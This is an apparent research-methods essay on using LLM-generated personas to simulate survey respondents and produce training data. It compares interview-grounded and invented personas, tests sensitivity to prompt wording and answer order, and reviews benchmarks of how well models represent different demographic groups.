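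In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built personas from interviews instead. They recruited 1,052 US adults to match the country on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked about the person's life story and then their views of society, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts average 6,491 words. The generating model receives a participant's transcript and imitates that person.

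Each participant received $60, which also covered a round of surveys and experiments, so pay alone came to about $63,000. A sample of that size would include only about 21 members of group C. Recruiting the 333 needed for equal allocation would cost roughly $20,000 in pay, and finding that many willing members of a small community may be harder than paying them.

Real personal details also make the people who provide them easier to identify. In Wang, Shan and Ku's sample of Pew respondents, four demographic fields single out 0.1% of people, and adding eight survey answers raises that to 90%. Neighbours could presumably identify almost anyone from their life story.

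### Normalised accuracy

The number most often quoted for interview-grounded agents is 85%, from the first version of Park and colleagues' study. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, it is easy to misread. The agents did not give the same answer as their person 85% of the time. Participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later, and the researchers divided one agreement rate by the other:

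$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the agent matches}}{\text{share of those answers that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

Dividing accounts for people's inconsistency, since it would be unfair to expect an agent to predict an answer that the person who gave it would not repeat. On the same measure, personas built from demographic labels reached about 70% in that version.

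A later revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants, reports raw figures for 150 questions. The last column shows each figure divided by the participants' own consistency.

| What the answer is based on | Raw match | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
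| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalised scores make every method look good, because a program that knows nothing about anyone and always picks the most popular answer already scores 75%. Improvement over that baseline is a better guide to how well a method captures a person. The baseline falls 20.2 points short of the person's own consistency. Personas built from labels close 1.1 points of that gap, those built from an interview close 10.1, and those built from an interview and survey answers close 13.5.

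Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. If someone says yes to a question nine times in ten, at random, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But an agent that always says yes will match them 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 110% (0.9/0.82).

### What happens when a model adds the detail

Many people who build personas assume that more detailed descriptions simulate people more faithfully. DeepPersona, for instance, gives each persona hundreds of attributes. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* by adding one attribute at a time. They had a model answer a fixed set of questions about tastes and attitudes as each persona, then averaged its internal activations over the answers to get one point in space per persona. If detail makes personas more distinct,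 the points should move apart.

Adding detail to the personas brought them closer together. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas with only an age and a gender was 14.38. It fell to 7.55 with education added, 6.33 with a decision-making style and 5.90 with a personal background. Nemotron and PersonaHub personas were also closer together than the age-and-gender ones, at 5.25 and 6.84. Length did not cause the drop, since descriptions of 15 and 2,050 tokens (word fragments) with the same attributes gave distances of 14.6 and 15.4. The distance fell by 35% in the pretrained version of the model and 59% in the post-trained version, so post-training seems to make the problem worse.

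The smaller distance alone does not show that the richer personas were less accurate. A model given only the description "a woman of 70" may exaggerate the effects of age and gender because it has no other information about her. Some of the distance lost with the richer personas could have come from this exaggeration.

The same researchers' prediction tests are harder to dismiss. Groups of personas defined by age and gender correctly predicted whether a marketing email would get many clicks 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles. For companies' social media posts, the figures were 62% and 53%, against 50% for chance. But GPT-5.2 wrote the detailed profiles to describe each brand's ideal customers, so they covered a narrower range of people as well as containing more detail. The task was also to predict a crowd's behaviour, which doesn't require getting any individual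 right. The comparison is a good reason to distrust invented customers, but it is much weaker evidence about personas built from interviews.

Lengthening a persona's description made little difference to moral judgments. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added 1,200–1,500 tokens of description to ten personas without changing their attributes. Agreement with human moral judgments had ranged from 0.43 to 0.82, and it changed by at most 0.04 for any persona.

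Adding detail to a persona also does little to vary the wording of a model's answers. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) took 100 PersonaHub personas and cut each to its first clause, which removed details such as a PR manager's insights into press releases. Models then answered 100 creative-writing prompts as the full and the shortened personas. They measured repetition partly by how much a file of the answers could be compressed, since repetitive text shrinks more. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 shrank by a factor of 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a full one. Limiting the model to the length of a human answer, without a persona, gave 2.29.

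The human answers shrank by 2.51, so on this measure DeepSeek's answers were more varied than people's even without a persona. This is a reason to be wary of treating varied wording as evidence of varied views. The nurse and the shopkeeper could use different words to say that family is important.

Invented detail can also push opinions in one direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million US personas with six open models, at four levels:

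1. Census attributes only, with no contribution from a model.
2. The same, with a model choosing further facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists.
3. The same, with a model also writing in subjective attributes such as politics and leisure interests.
4. A free description that a model writes from the census attributes.

One example persona is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who practises Mandarin and taps his feet when he concentrates. In simulations of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, personas built only from census data came closest to the real result. The more of a persona a model had written, the further the simulated vote moved to the left, and at the fourth level the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left. At the third level the model assigns political affiliations, which may directly cause part of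 the shift.

The shift also appeared outside politics. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap polluting one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the answers shifted but not which level was right. A possible cause is the tone of the descriptions, which became more cheerful as the model wrote more, often using words like "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship.

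That matters a great deal for the question about the ageing parent, because the developer can lose dissenters while still writing the personas. Suppose 90% of group C members on good terms with their parents accept the duty and 60% of those who are estranged do. If 30% of the group are estranged, 81% of the group accept it. If a model writes only 5% of the personas as estranged, the figure rises to 88.5%, even if every persona answers as a real person in its situation would.

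Wang, Shan and Ku found that adding even plain factual details to a persona can make opinion estimates worse. In one condition, they replaced the respondent's record with an unrelated Nemotron persona. With four fields, the unrelated persona improved estimates of overall opinion about as much as the respondent's own record did. With nine fields, including exact age, occupation and city, the estimates were worse than with no profile at all.

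### What happens when a person supplies it

Twins built from people's own answers should do well if invented details are the only problem. Peng and colleagues invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies and had their twins answer the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to online privacy. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale.

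| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic labels | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins built from more than two hours of questions were barely more accurate than personas built from 14 labels, though their answers correlated better with people's real answers. Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. If two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, labels-only personas might answer 3 for both, and their twins 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the twins put the two people in the right order. A twin of the shopkeeper might correctly show that he feels more strongly than his neighbour but be wrong about how strongly. On average, twins also answered more like the labels-only persona of the same person than like the person.

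Park and colleagues ran a similar check and got the opposite result. Their personas built from interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time and matched a model with no information about the person 64% of the time. Personas built from labels alone matched the person 61% of the time and that model 75% of the time.

The two studies scored answers differently. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey, whereas Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so a cautious answer in the middle of the scale loses little credit. The studies also used different models. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and the newer models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not beat their best GPT-4.1 result.

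I think a third difference matters more, which is how relevant the information is to the question. More than half the answers used to build each twin are about personality, and Hu and colleagues' selection by personality likewise did little for other questionnaires. The interviews cover family, work, religion and politics, as the General Social Survey does. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but estimate that the answers to about one question in ten still appear in the transcripts and that four in ten more can be inferred from them. Interviews contain little information relevant to economic games with real money, and using them there brought no improvement over labels.

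Generating training data requires a model to reason about new cases, so it matters more whether an interview helps with situations the person never discussed. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere tested this in HugAgent, with 54 participants and questions about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, adding the person's own interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 40% to 63%. The best model reached 69%, while participants matched their own earlier answers 86% of the time two weeks later.

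Longer interviews did not reliably help. One Qwen model's score fell from 62% to 59% as it received more rounds of conversation. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether someone would change position, although when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. An agent built from the shopkeeper's interview might well reproduce his rule but fail to predict whether he would still apply it to a father who beat his children.

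Building personas from real survey answers does not remove stereotypes either. The Pew Research Center built synthetic versions of its survey panelists from their demographics and earlier answers. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that these synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

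### How much the source of the detail explains

There is a simple reason to expect little from invented detail. Let *L* be a real person's labels, *Y* that person's answer, and *D* a detail that a model writes after seeing only the labels. Then

$$P(Y \mid L, D) = P(Y \mid L)$$

The model made up detail *D* without any contact with the person, so *D* cannot add information about them. It can improve or worsen how the model uses the labels, but a perfect predictor would ignore it. A detail that comes from the person can add information that the labels don't contain.

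Park and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would face. With labels it reached 62.2%, barely above the score for always choosing the most popular answer, and with interviews and survey answers it reached 75.2%. Even after training on the questions, the model could not recover from labels what people had told the interviewer.

The distinction between real and invented detail accounts well for the results of Li and colleagues, the marketing profiles, and the Nemotron fields that made estimates worse, and it explains why interviews could still produce gains. It does not explain the results for Peng and colleagues' twins, which contain only real answers. Nor does it explain why the paragraph that Park and colleagues' participants wrote about themselves was no more useful than labels. Detail seems to help when it both comes from the person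 and bears on the question, which is roughly the kind of detail a good interviewer's follow-up questions are meant to draw out.

Interview agents scored almost as well with a random fifth of the transcript (67.1%) as with all of it (69.4%). For a developer with a fixed budget, this suggests shorter interviews with more members of group C, preferably about families and obligations, though none of these studies tested short interviews.

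Training data doesn't have to predict what particular individuals would say, so some details can be invented. A developer may want the shopkeeper's reasoning applied to a flood, a divorce or a sister abroad, and a model can make up those circumstances without presenting them as real events. Paglieri and colleagues' work with invented personas shows that deliberate design can also produce a wider spread of answers. But neither invented circumstances nor deliberate design can supply a way of reasoning that the generating model has never learned. If the model doesn't know that group C regards the house as belonging to the family, it will probably treat the house as one person's property, however many childhoods in group C it invents.

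Interviews can supply that, but the usual score barely falls when it is removed. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but not the speaker's language, accuracy in predicting survey answers fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A summary of the shopkeeper's interview might read "believes children should house their parents", which would be enough to predict his survey answer but would omit his objection to the question.

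## Testing sensitivity to wording, answer order and format

When developers put a persona into a prompt, they make many choices that have nothing to do with the person. The prompt can say "You are a retired bus driver" or "Think of a retired bus driver", and it can list "yes" before or after "no". If such choices change the answers as much as replacing the bus driver with a nurse does, the variety in the data comes from how the prompt is written, and there is little point in comparing it with the variety among real people. Developers should therefore test the effect of these choices before running any other check. The test is also inexpensive because it needs no human answers. Some studies still skip it. For example, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared persona answers with World Values Survey data but did not estimate how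 much they varied across paraphrases or repeated runs.

### How the prompt introduces the persona

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers that simulate people and found little agreement on how to do it. Most addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and a few wrote an interview in which the persona has already stated its gender and ethnicity. The prompts conveyed identity with a plain label, a form-like entry (gender "female") or a name such as Ms. Garcia.

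Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations of the three formats and the three ways of signalling identity on five open models. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as personas from 15 groups, each combining an ethnicity and a gender, and answered 100 questions from OpinionQA as personas from eight of those groups. To detect stereotyping, they counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of white or male personas. "Heritage" was a marked word for most of the non-white groups.

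Names and the interview format both reduced the number of marked words in all five models. The language OLMo-2-32B wrote in also depended on the prompt format. It wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt said to think of a Hispanic man, woman or nonbinary person, 72.2% when the prompt used "You are", and none when it used an interview or a surname. Nonbinary personas had the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions, and Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did poorly. Names and interviews narrowed the gaps in marked words between groups.

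A model that doesn't connect a surname with the intended group will also write fewer stereotypes, which weakens the case for using names. One model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose name was supposed to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. In the survey task, names brought the answers significantly closer to those of the real group in only one model and moved them further away in another. The interview format brought them closer in four of the five models. With OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model, the average distance from the human answers was 0.12 for interviews with labels and 0.14 for every other combination, compared with 0.25 for random answers. But interviews made some models answer as an AI assistant instead of the persona. Gemma-3-27B did so every time for some combinations of prompt and group, and Lutz and colleagues removed such texts before scoring the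 rest.

### The order of the persona's facts

The order in which a prompt lists someone's age, party and religion should not affect the opinions a model attributes to that person. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested this with 200 respondents from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, each respondent's demographics and ideology and asked for the person's position on 30 policies. They did this 100 times, randomizing the order of the facts but keeping the wording the same. Support for one abortion policy, concerning rape, incest and danger to the mother's life, ranged from 21% to 41%. The gap between the highest and lowest results was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 policies and at least 6 points on all of them.

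The gap between the highest and lowest of 100 runs is larger than the difference a developer would usually see. The standard deviation across runs was between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so two random orders would typically give results about 1.5 to 4.5 points apart. Some of this variation may be chance, since the study does not separate the effect of order from the variation between identical runs, but chance cannot explain all of it. If 200 personas answer independently and 31% of them are in favour on average, chance gives the total a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points, and the observed standard deviation on the abortion policy was 4.0. Shor and colleagues ran the order test on this one model only, so it is unknown whether newer models react as strongly.

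### The order and form of the answers

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, without using personas. The models tended to choose the answer labelled "A", regardless of its content. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the pretrained models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question, and most of the differences between those models disappeared.

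Once the answer order was shuffled, a model could also look close to a group simply because that group was evenly split. Suppose a model picks the first answer 70% of the time, whatever the question. It answers yes to the question about the ageing parent 70% of the time when "yes" comes first and 30% of the time when "no" does, which averages to 50%. The model then looks most like group B, where 55% agree, even though its answers depend only on the order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, across several surveys, models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly split. Santurkar and colleagues, who created OpinionQA, had concluded that pretrained models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. These groups had the most evenly split answers on the questions they used.

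Later models answer much more consistently if the developer uses a good method to collect their answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used ten open models to simulate 32 million answers by US and German survey respondents. They listed the options in the original and the reverse order, and either with letters or as full text. The table shows how well the same persona's answers agreed across these four versions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

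| How the researchers obtained the answer | 1–3 | 7–8 | 32–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word fragment | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Forced choice from the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Stated probabilities for all options | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a score of 0.74 would mean that two versions agree for 87% of personas. First-fragment probabilities were unreliable even in the largest models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues relied on them, so part of their result may come from the method. Lutz and colleagues also used them for the survey task and kept the answers in one order, so their free-text results are more trustworthy than their survey results.

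Forced-choice and free-text answers are about equally stable, but Ahnert and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' choices from a list differed strongly from what they wrote freely. Because the training data consists of free text, the developer should test free-text answers and have a second model identify the stance in each. With a forced choice, the shopkeeper from group C would also be unable to object to the question.

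### Language and temperature

There is much less evidence on the effect of prompt language. Ahnert and colleagues used German prompts for German surveys and English prompts for American surveys, so they could not separate the effect of language from that of country. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 European countries but wrote every prompt in English. A developer who plans to train in several languages should treat each translation as another wording and test it.

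Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, can add variety that doesn't come from the personas. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that ordinary personas are too predictable, with opinions on unrelated issues 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among real people. A higher temperature, instructions to be diverse and added backstories all weakened these correlations, but mainly by adding noise. When the researchers put the questions to Qwen personas again, the answers were only 33–59% as reliable as those of real people. When they forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

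Lowering the temperature, by contrast, can hide sensitivity to wording. At zero, a persona will give nearly the same answer every time to the same prompt, even if a paraphrase would reverse it. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) separately measures how much personas differ from one another on a moral questionnaire and how stable each persona's ratings are. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same measures by asking each persona each question ten times in identical words, which measures randomness but not sensitivity to wording.

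### Splitting the variance

A better test varies the personas and the prompts together:

1. Draw 200 personas, with about 67 from each group, since a proportional sample would contain only 4 from group C.
2. Write four versions of the prompt that mean the same but differ in role format, order of facts and phrasing.
3. Run each version with the two opposing answers in both orders. This makes eight prompts and 1,600 replies per question.
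4. Place each reply on a scale from 0 (no duty to take the parent in) to 10 (an absolute duty).

Each reply then has four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a* is how far persona *i* sits from it, *b* is how far prompt *j* shifts everyone, and *e* is the remainder. The remainder contains both randomness and any reaction to the wording that is peculiar to one persona. To estimate its variance, *R*, subtract the persona and prompt effects from every reply, square what is left, add up the squares and divide by 199 × 7. The averages also contain a little of the remainder, which has to come off:

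$$V_{\text{persona}} = S^2_{\text{persona averages}} - \frac{R}{8} \qquad V_{\text{prompt}} = S^2_{\text{prompt averages}} - \frac{R}{200}$$

where *S*² is the variance of the 200 persona averages or of the 8 prompt averages. Two invented generating models might give these results:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the persona averages | 4.10 | 1.50 |
| Variance of the prompt averages | 0.304 | 1.212 |
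| **Persona** | 4.00 (78%) | 1.20 (25%) |
| **Prompt** | 0.30 (6%) | 1.20 (25%) |
| **Remainder** | 0.80 (16%) | 2.40 (50%) |
| Total | 5.10 | 4.80 |

The personas' replies to any two prompts correlate at about 0.83 in model X but only about 0.33 in model Y. The spread of the replies is about the same in both models, so judging diversity by spread alone would miss this difference.

There is no standard threshold, but a reasonable rule is to stop if the personas account for less than half the total, because all other factors together then affect the replies more than the personas do. Model X passes and model Y fails. Before rejecting a model that fails, the developer can run the same prompts again to see how much of the remainder is randomness, which a lower temperature would reduce. This would not make model Y suitable, because even with no remainder, changing the prompt would change its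 replies as much as changing the persona would.

With only eight prompts, the estimate of the prompt variance is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from under half to about four times the estimate. Model X would still pass if the variance were four times the estimate, but a closer case would need more prompts. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, give a reason to use the available calls on new wordings instead of repeats. They asked simulated shoppers about sneakers and boots, with 50 personas and 100 calls per persona for each product. Using one 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, they detected the difference in preference 49% of the time with 5 wordings repeated 20 times each, and every time with 20 wordings repeated 5 times each.

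The test works only on questions that divide people, since persona variance will be small wherever nearly everyone agrees. A high persona share also doesn't prove that the answers are realistic. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the attributes in the personas predicted about 70% of the variance in the models' answers but only 19% of the variance in the answers of the real people the personas were based on. A model that gave every member of group A a 2, every member of B a 5 and every member of C a 9 would pass the test perfectly while reducing each group to a stereotype. The developer should therefore also run the calculation within each group.

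### Which remedies help

Spreading the personas over several prompts reduces the error that comes from relying on a single prompt, and it requires no extra calls. In model X, the average of 200 personas who all receive one prompt has a standard error of 0.57 points on the ten-point scale. Increasing the number of personas to 10,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.55, because they all share that prompt's shift. Giving each of the eight prompts to 25 of the original 200 personas lowers it to 0.25.

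Ignoring the shared shift can also lead to false findings of difference. Helm and Priebe compared one set of sneaker messages with another, so there was no preference to find. With 50 personas, 5 wordings and 5 repeats, a standard significance test still detected a preference between 35% and 71% of the time in nine of their ten models, instead of the expected 5%. A test that treats wordings rather than personas as the independent units lowered the false positive rate to about 5%.

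Averaging works less well for training data than for surveys. A developer can average survey answers across wordings, but each training text comes from a single prompt. If the bus driver accepts the duty under one wording and rejects it under another, both texts go into the data as his view. Helm and Priebe's estimates suggest that such reversals are common, since only 9–48% of the effect of wording was a shift shared by all personas and the rest differed from persona to persona. The developer could keep only personas whose stance stays the same under most of the prompts. However, if the model tends to return to a group's typical answer, this might remove mainly personas who disagree with their group, such as the members of group C who reject the duty.

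Shuffling the answer options cancels a model's preference for "A", but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the remaining answers may not reflect any underlying opinion. Asking the model for the whole distribution of answers works better for estimating percentages, as Jang and colleagues also found. Ahnert and colleagues compared methods and found that having the model state a probability for every option gave consistently good matches with the answers of real subgroups, although these probabilities were less stable across formats than a forced choice. A developer could use such estimates to decide how many personas in each group should accept the duty, but not what their reasons should be.

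None of these remedies removes a bias that the generating model shows under every prompt. Helm and Priebe averaged over dozens of wordings and still found that an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers while a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots. Running the test on a second generating model would reveal such a disagreement, but only human answers can show which model is closer to the truth.

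## Finding out which groups the generating model can speak for

A generating model can pass the wording test with stable answers that are right for group A and wrong for group C. The developer can detect this only by comparing the model's answers with real people's. The comparison has to be made separately for each group, because group C contributes just 2% of any overall figure.

### Why steerability is uneven

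A model learns a group's views from text, and members of small communities have written little of it. Much of the text about them comes from journalists, scholars and neighbours, so the model has to simulate members from other people's accounts. Whole countries have a milder form of this problem. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Augenstein, 2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics covering 12 countries and split their answers into 70 million claims. On country-specific topics, what the models had memorised reflected English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge. The variety of claims has grown substantially over three years, but these were factual claims, and a community's moral reasoning is probably harder to learn second-hand.

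Post-training gives a model's answers a characteristic style. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used factorial survey experiments, which describe a person or situation, vary details such as gender or religion, and ask for a judgment each time. Human respondents mostly showed the expected biases against marginalised groups, whereas instruction-tuned models often favoured those groups. The paper attributes this to the models giving socially desirable answers rather than to a general bias towards marginalised people. A persona from a community that distrusts outsiders is therefore likely to sound more tolerant than the community's real members.

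The house style also makes models overconfident when they predict people's answers. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 13 pretrained models and their post-trained versions predict the way human answers divide. It sorted the questions by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly across the options. When people agreed, post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and above that post-training made predictions worse. On the question about the ageing parent, groups A and B have entropies of 0.88 and 0.99, so a pretrained model might predict their answers better. Post-training helps on average at group C's entropy of 0.47, but it may not help for this group, since its members agree on something that most other people reject.

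Models may also refuse to voice some views, or soften them. In the same benchmark, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suspect that safety training inhibits such answers. But the models were equally bad at predicting how funny people find jokes, which safety training doesn't obviously explain. GPT-4.1 also did very well on one questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. Refusal was only a minor cause of the failures that Dierking and colleagues studied, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model can express every view.

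Models have trouble with unusual combinations of traits even when each trait is familiar. Shor and colleagues, for example, found much lower accuracy for less common groups such as Black Republicans. The same problem arises with members of group C who reject the duty, because everything else in their description points to the opposite answer.

### Comparing each group with two baselines

An error of 20 points means little until one knows how well a very simple method would do. Two such methods are useful here. A uniform guess gives every answer the same probability and requires no knowledge of anyone. The population average gives every group the answers of the whole survey, which requires knowing the population but nothing about the groups in it. The developer can score a model against either one:

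$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,B)}\right)$$

Here *P* is the group's real distribution of answers, *Q* is the model's and *B* is the baseline's. A perfect model scores 100, one that equals the baseline scores 0, and one that is worse than the baseline scores below 0. For a yes-or-no question, the total variation distance is the difference in the share who say yes. The table applies this score to the invented population and an invented model.

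| Group | Really agree | Model's figure | Model's error | Error of uniform guess (50%) | Error of population average (35.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 32% | 2 | 20 | 5.7 |
| B | 55% | 47% | 8 | 5 | 19.3 |
| C | 90% | 45% | 45 | 40 | 54.3 |

The model's overall figure is 35.0%, only 0.7 points from the truth, although its figure for group C is off by 45 points. It beats the population average for all three groups. That baseline is easy to beat for group C, whose members disagree with almost everyone, and the model still does worse for them than a uniform guess. Most members of group A say no, so the uniform guess is easy to beat there. The model should therefore have to beat both baselines for each group. It narrowly fails for group B, but only because the group's members happen to be evenly split on this question, which makes a guess of 50% correct by luck. The developer should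 average over many questions before judging a group. A single question can also make the score meaningless, because dividing by a baseline error near zero gives an enormous value. Hu, Baumann and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the baseline's average error across a whole dataset.

Personas may still be useful when their answers are less accurate than the population average. That baseline comes from real survey answers, which the model has not had access to. Suppose a model estimated 10%, 35% and 70% for the three groups. Each estimate would be 20 points too low, and the estimates for groups A and B would be less accurate than the average, but the gaps between the groups would be exactly right. A developer who has a survey could correct the estimates by adding 20 points to each. Comparing the errors before and after such a shift shows how much of the error comes from a wrong overall level.

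Personas built from people's earlier answers need to be compared with a harder baseline. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, at filling in missing survey answers. The models did not always beat a program that relied only on how similar the questions were in meaning. If a person has said that families should share their money, such a program can guess their answer about housing parents without knowing what the person is like. The paper recommends making this comparison a standard part of such tests.

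All these tests need real answers from the group, and those answers are scarcest for the groups where they matter most. A national survey of 1,200 people would include about 24 members of group C, giving a margin of error of about 12 points for the group. It could detect the invented model's 45-point error but not a 10-point error. With 100 members, the margin falls to about 6 points.

### Early findings about American groups

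Two studies of older models found that models can be steered towards some groups' views better than others. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys and compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 US demographic groups. Their score is based on how far a model's answers would have to move along the response scale to match a group's, with 1 being a perfect match. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" scores higher than one that says "not at all".

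Without any persona, the models' answers matched the US public's about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other. Training on human feedback made the match worse, more for some groups than others. OpenAI's pretrained davinci had a match score of 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones. For text-davinci-003, a later model trained on feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. Every model represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

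Santurkar and colleagues then asked the models to answer as members of each group. They specified the group with an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's, but every group they had represented poorly remained poorly represented. The models' leanings also varied by topic, with generally liberal models giving conservative answers about religion. A developer therefore can't test a group on questions about immigration and assume that the result holds for questions about ageing parents.

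These scores are less certain than they looked in 2023, because Ahnert and colleagues and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found problems with first-fragment probabilities and evenly split groups. The effect of human feedback is better supported, because later work using other methods also found that post-training narrows the range of answers.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, studied free text, which is closer to what a developer would train on. They used survey data to find *incongruous personas*, in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable towards these personas than towards congruous ones, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead of the one in the prompt. This is a serious failure because the models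 had been told which opinion to express.

In that study, models trained on human feedback followed instructions better, especially for opinions associated with liberals and women, but wrote significantly less diverse views for each persona. A developer who checks only whether the text expresses the requested verdict would prefer such a model and might not notice that its personas all argue alike.

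### SimBench and the results from late 2026

SimBench, a benchmark by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, combines 20 datasets, ranging from opinion surveys to economic games and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. Models receive a description of a group and predict the distribution of its answers. The score is the one defined above, with the uniform guess as the baseline. Of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80 out of 100. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. With a score of 41 on the question about the parent, a model might put group C at 66% instead of 90%. The models also predicted stated attitudes better than choices in moral dilemmas, which is discouraging for anyone who wants them to write about hard cases.

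Hu, Baumann and colleagues used 6,343 test cases from five large surveys to see which groups models have difficulty with. They compared each model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question. The table shows the average change in score across the five best models when the prompt specified one trait.

| Trait in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
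| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religion | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 |
| Employment | −3.03 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Marital status | −1.80 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

The largest drops are for religion and politics, where people's moral views differ most and where labels such as "very religious" cover many kinds of reasoning. If Group C is a religious community, it would be in the worst category. But these figures average over everyone in a category. The religiosity figure includes devout people, occasional churchgoers and people with no religion, so it doesn't show that the models do worse on small faiths than on large ones. Hu, Baumann and colleagues also chose questions on which groups differ strongly, and they regard the drops as an upper bound. Their data include too few people to test combinations of traits,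 where the difficulties are probably greater.

Even the largest drop for a group is small compared with the models' shortfall for the general population. A model that scores 41 for the general population and 31 for religious groups is 59 points below a perfect score for the general population, and only 10 points lower for religious groups. On this evidence, unequal treatment is a real defect, but the models are also poor at predicting people in general.

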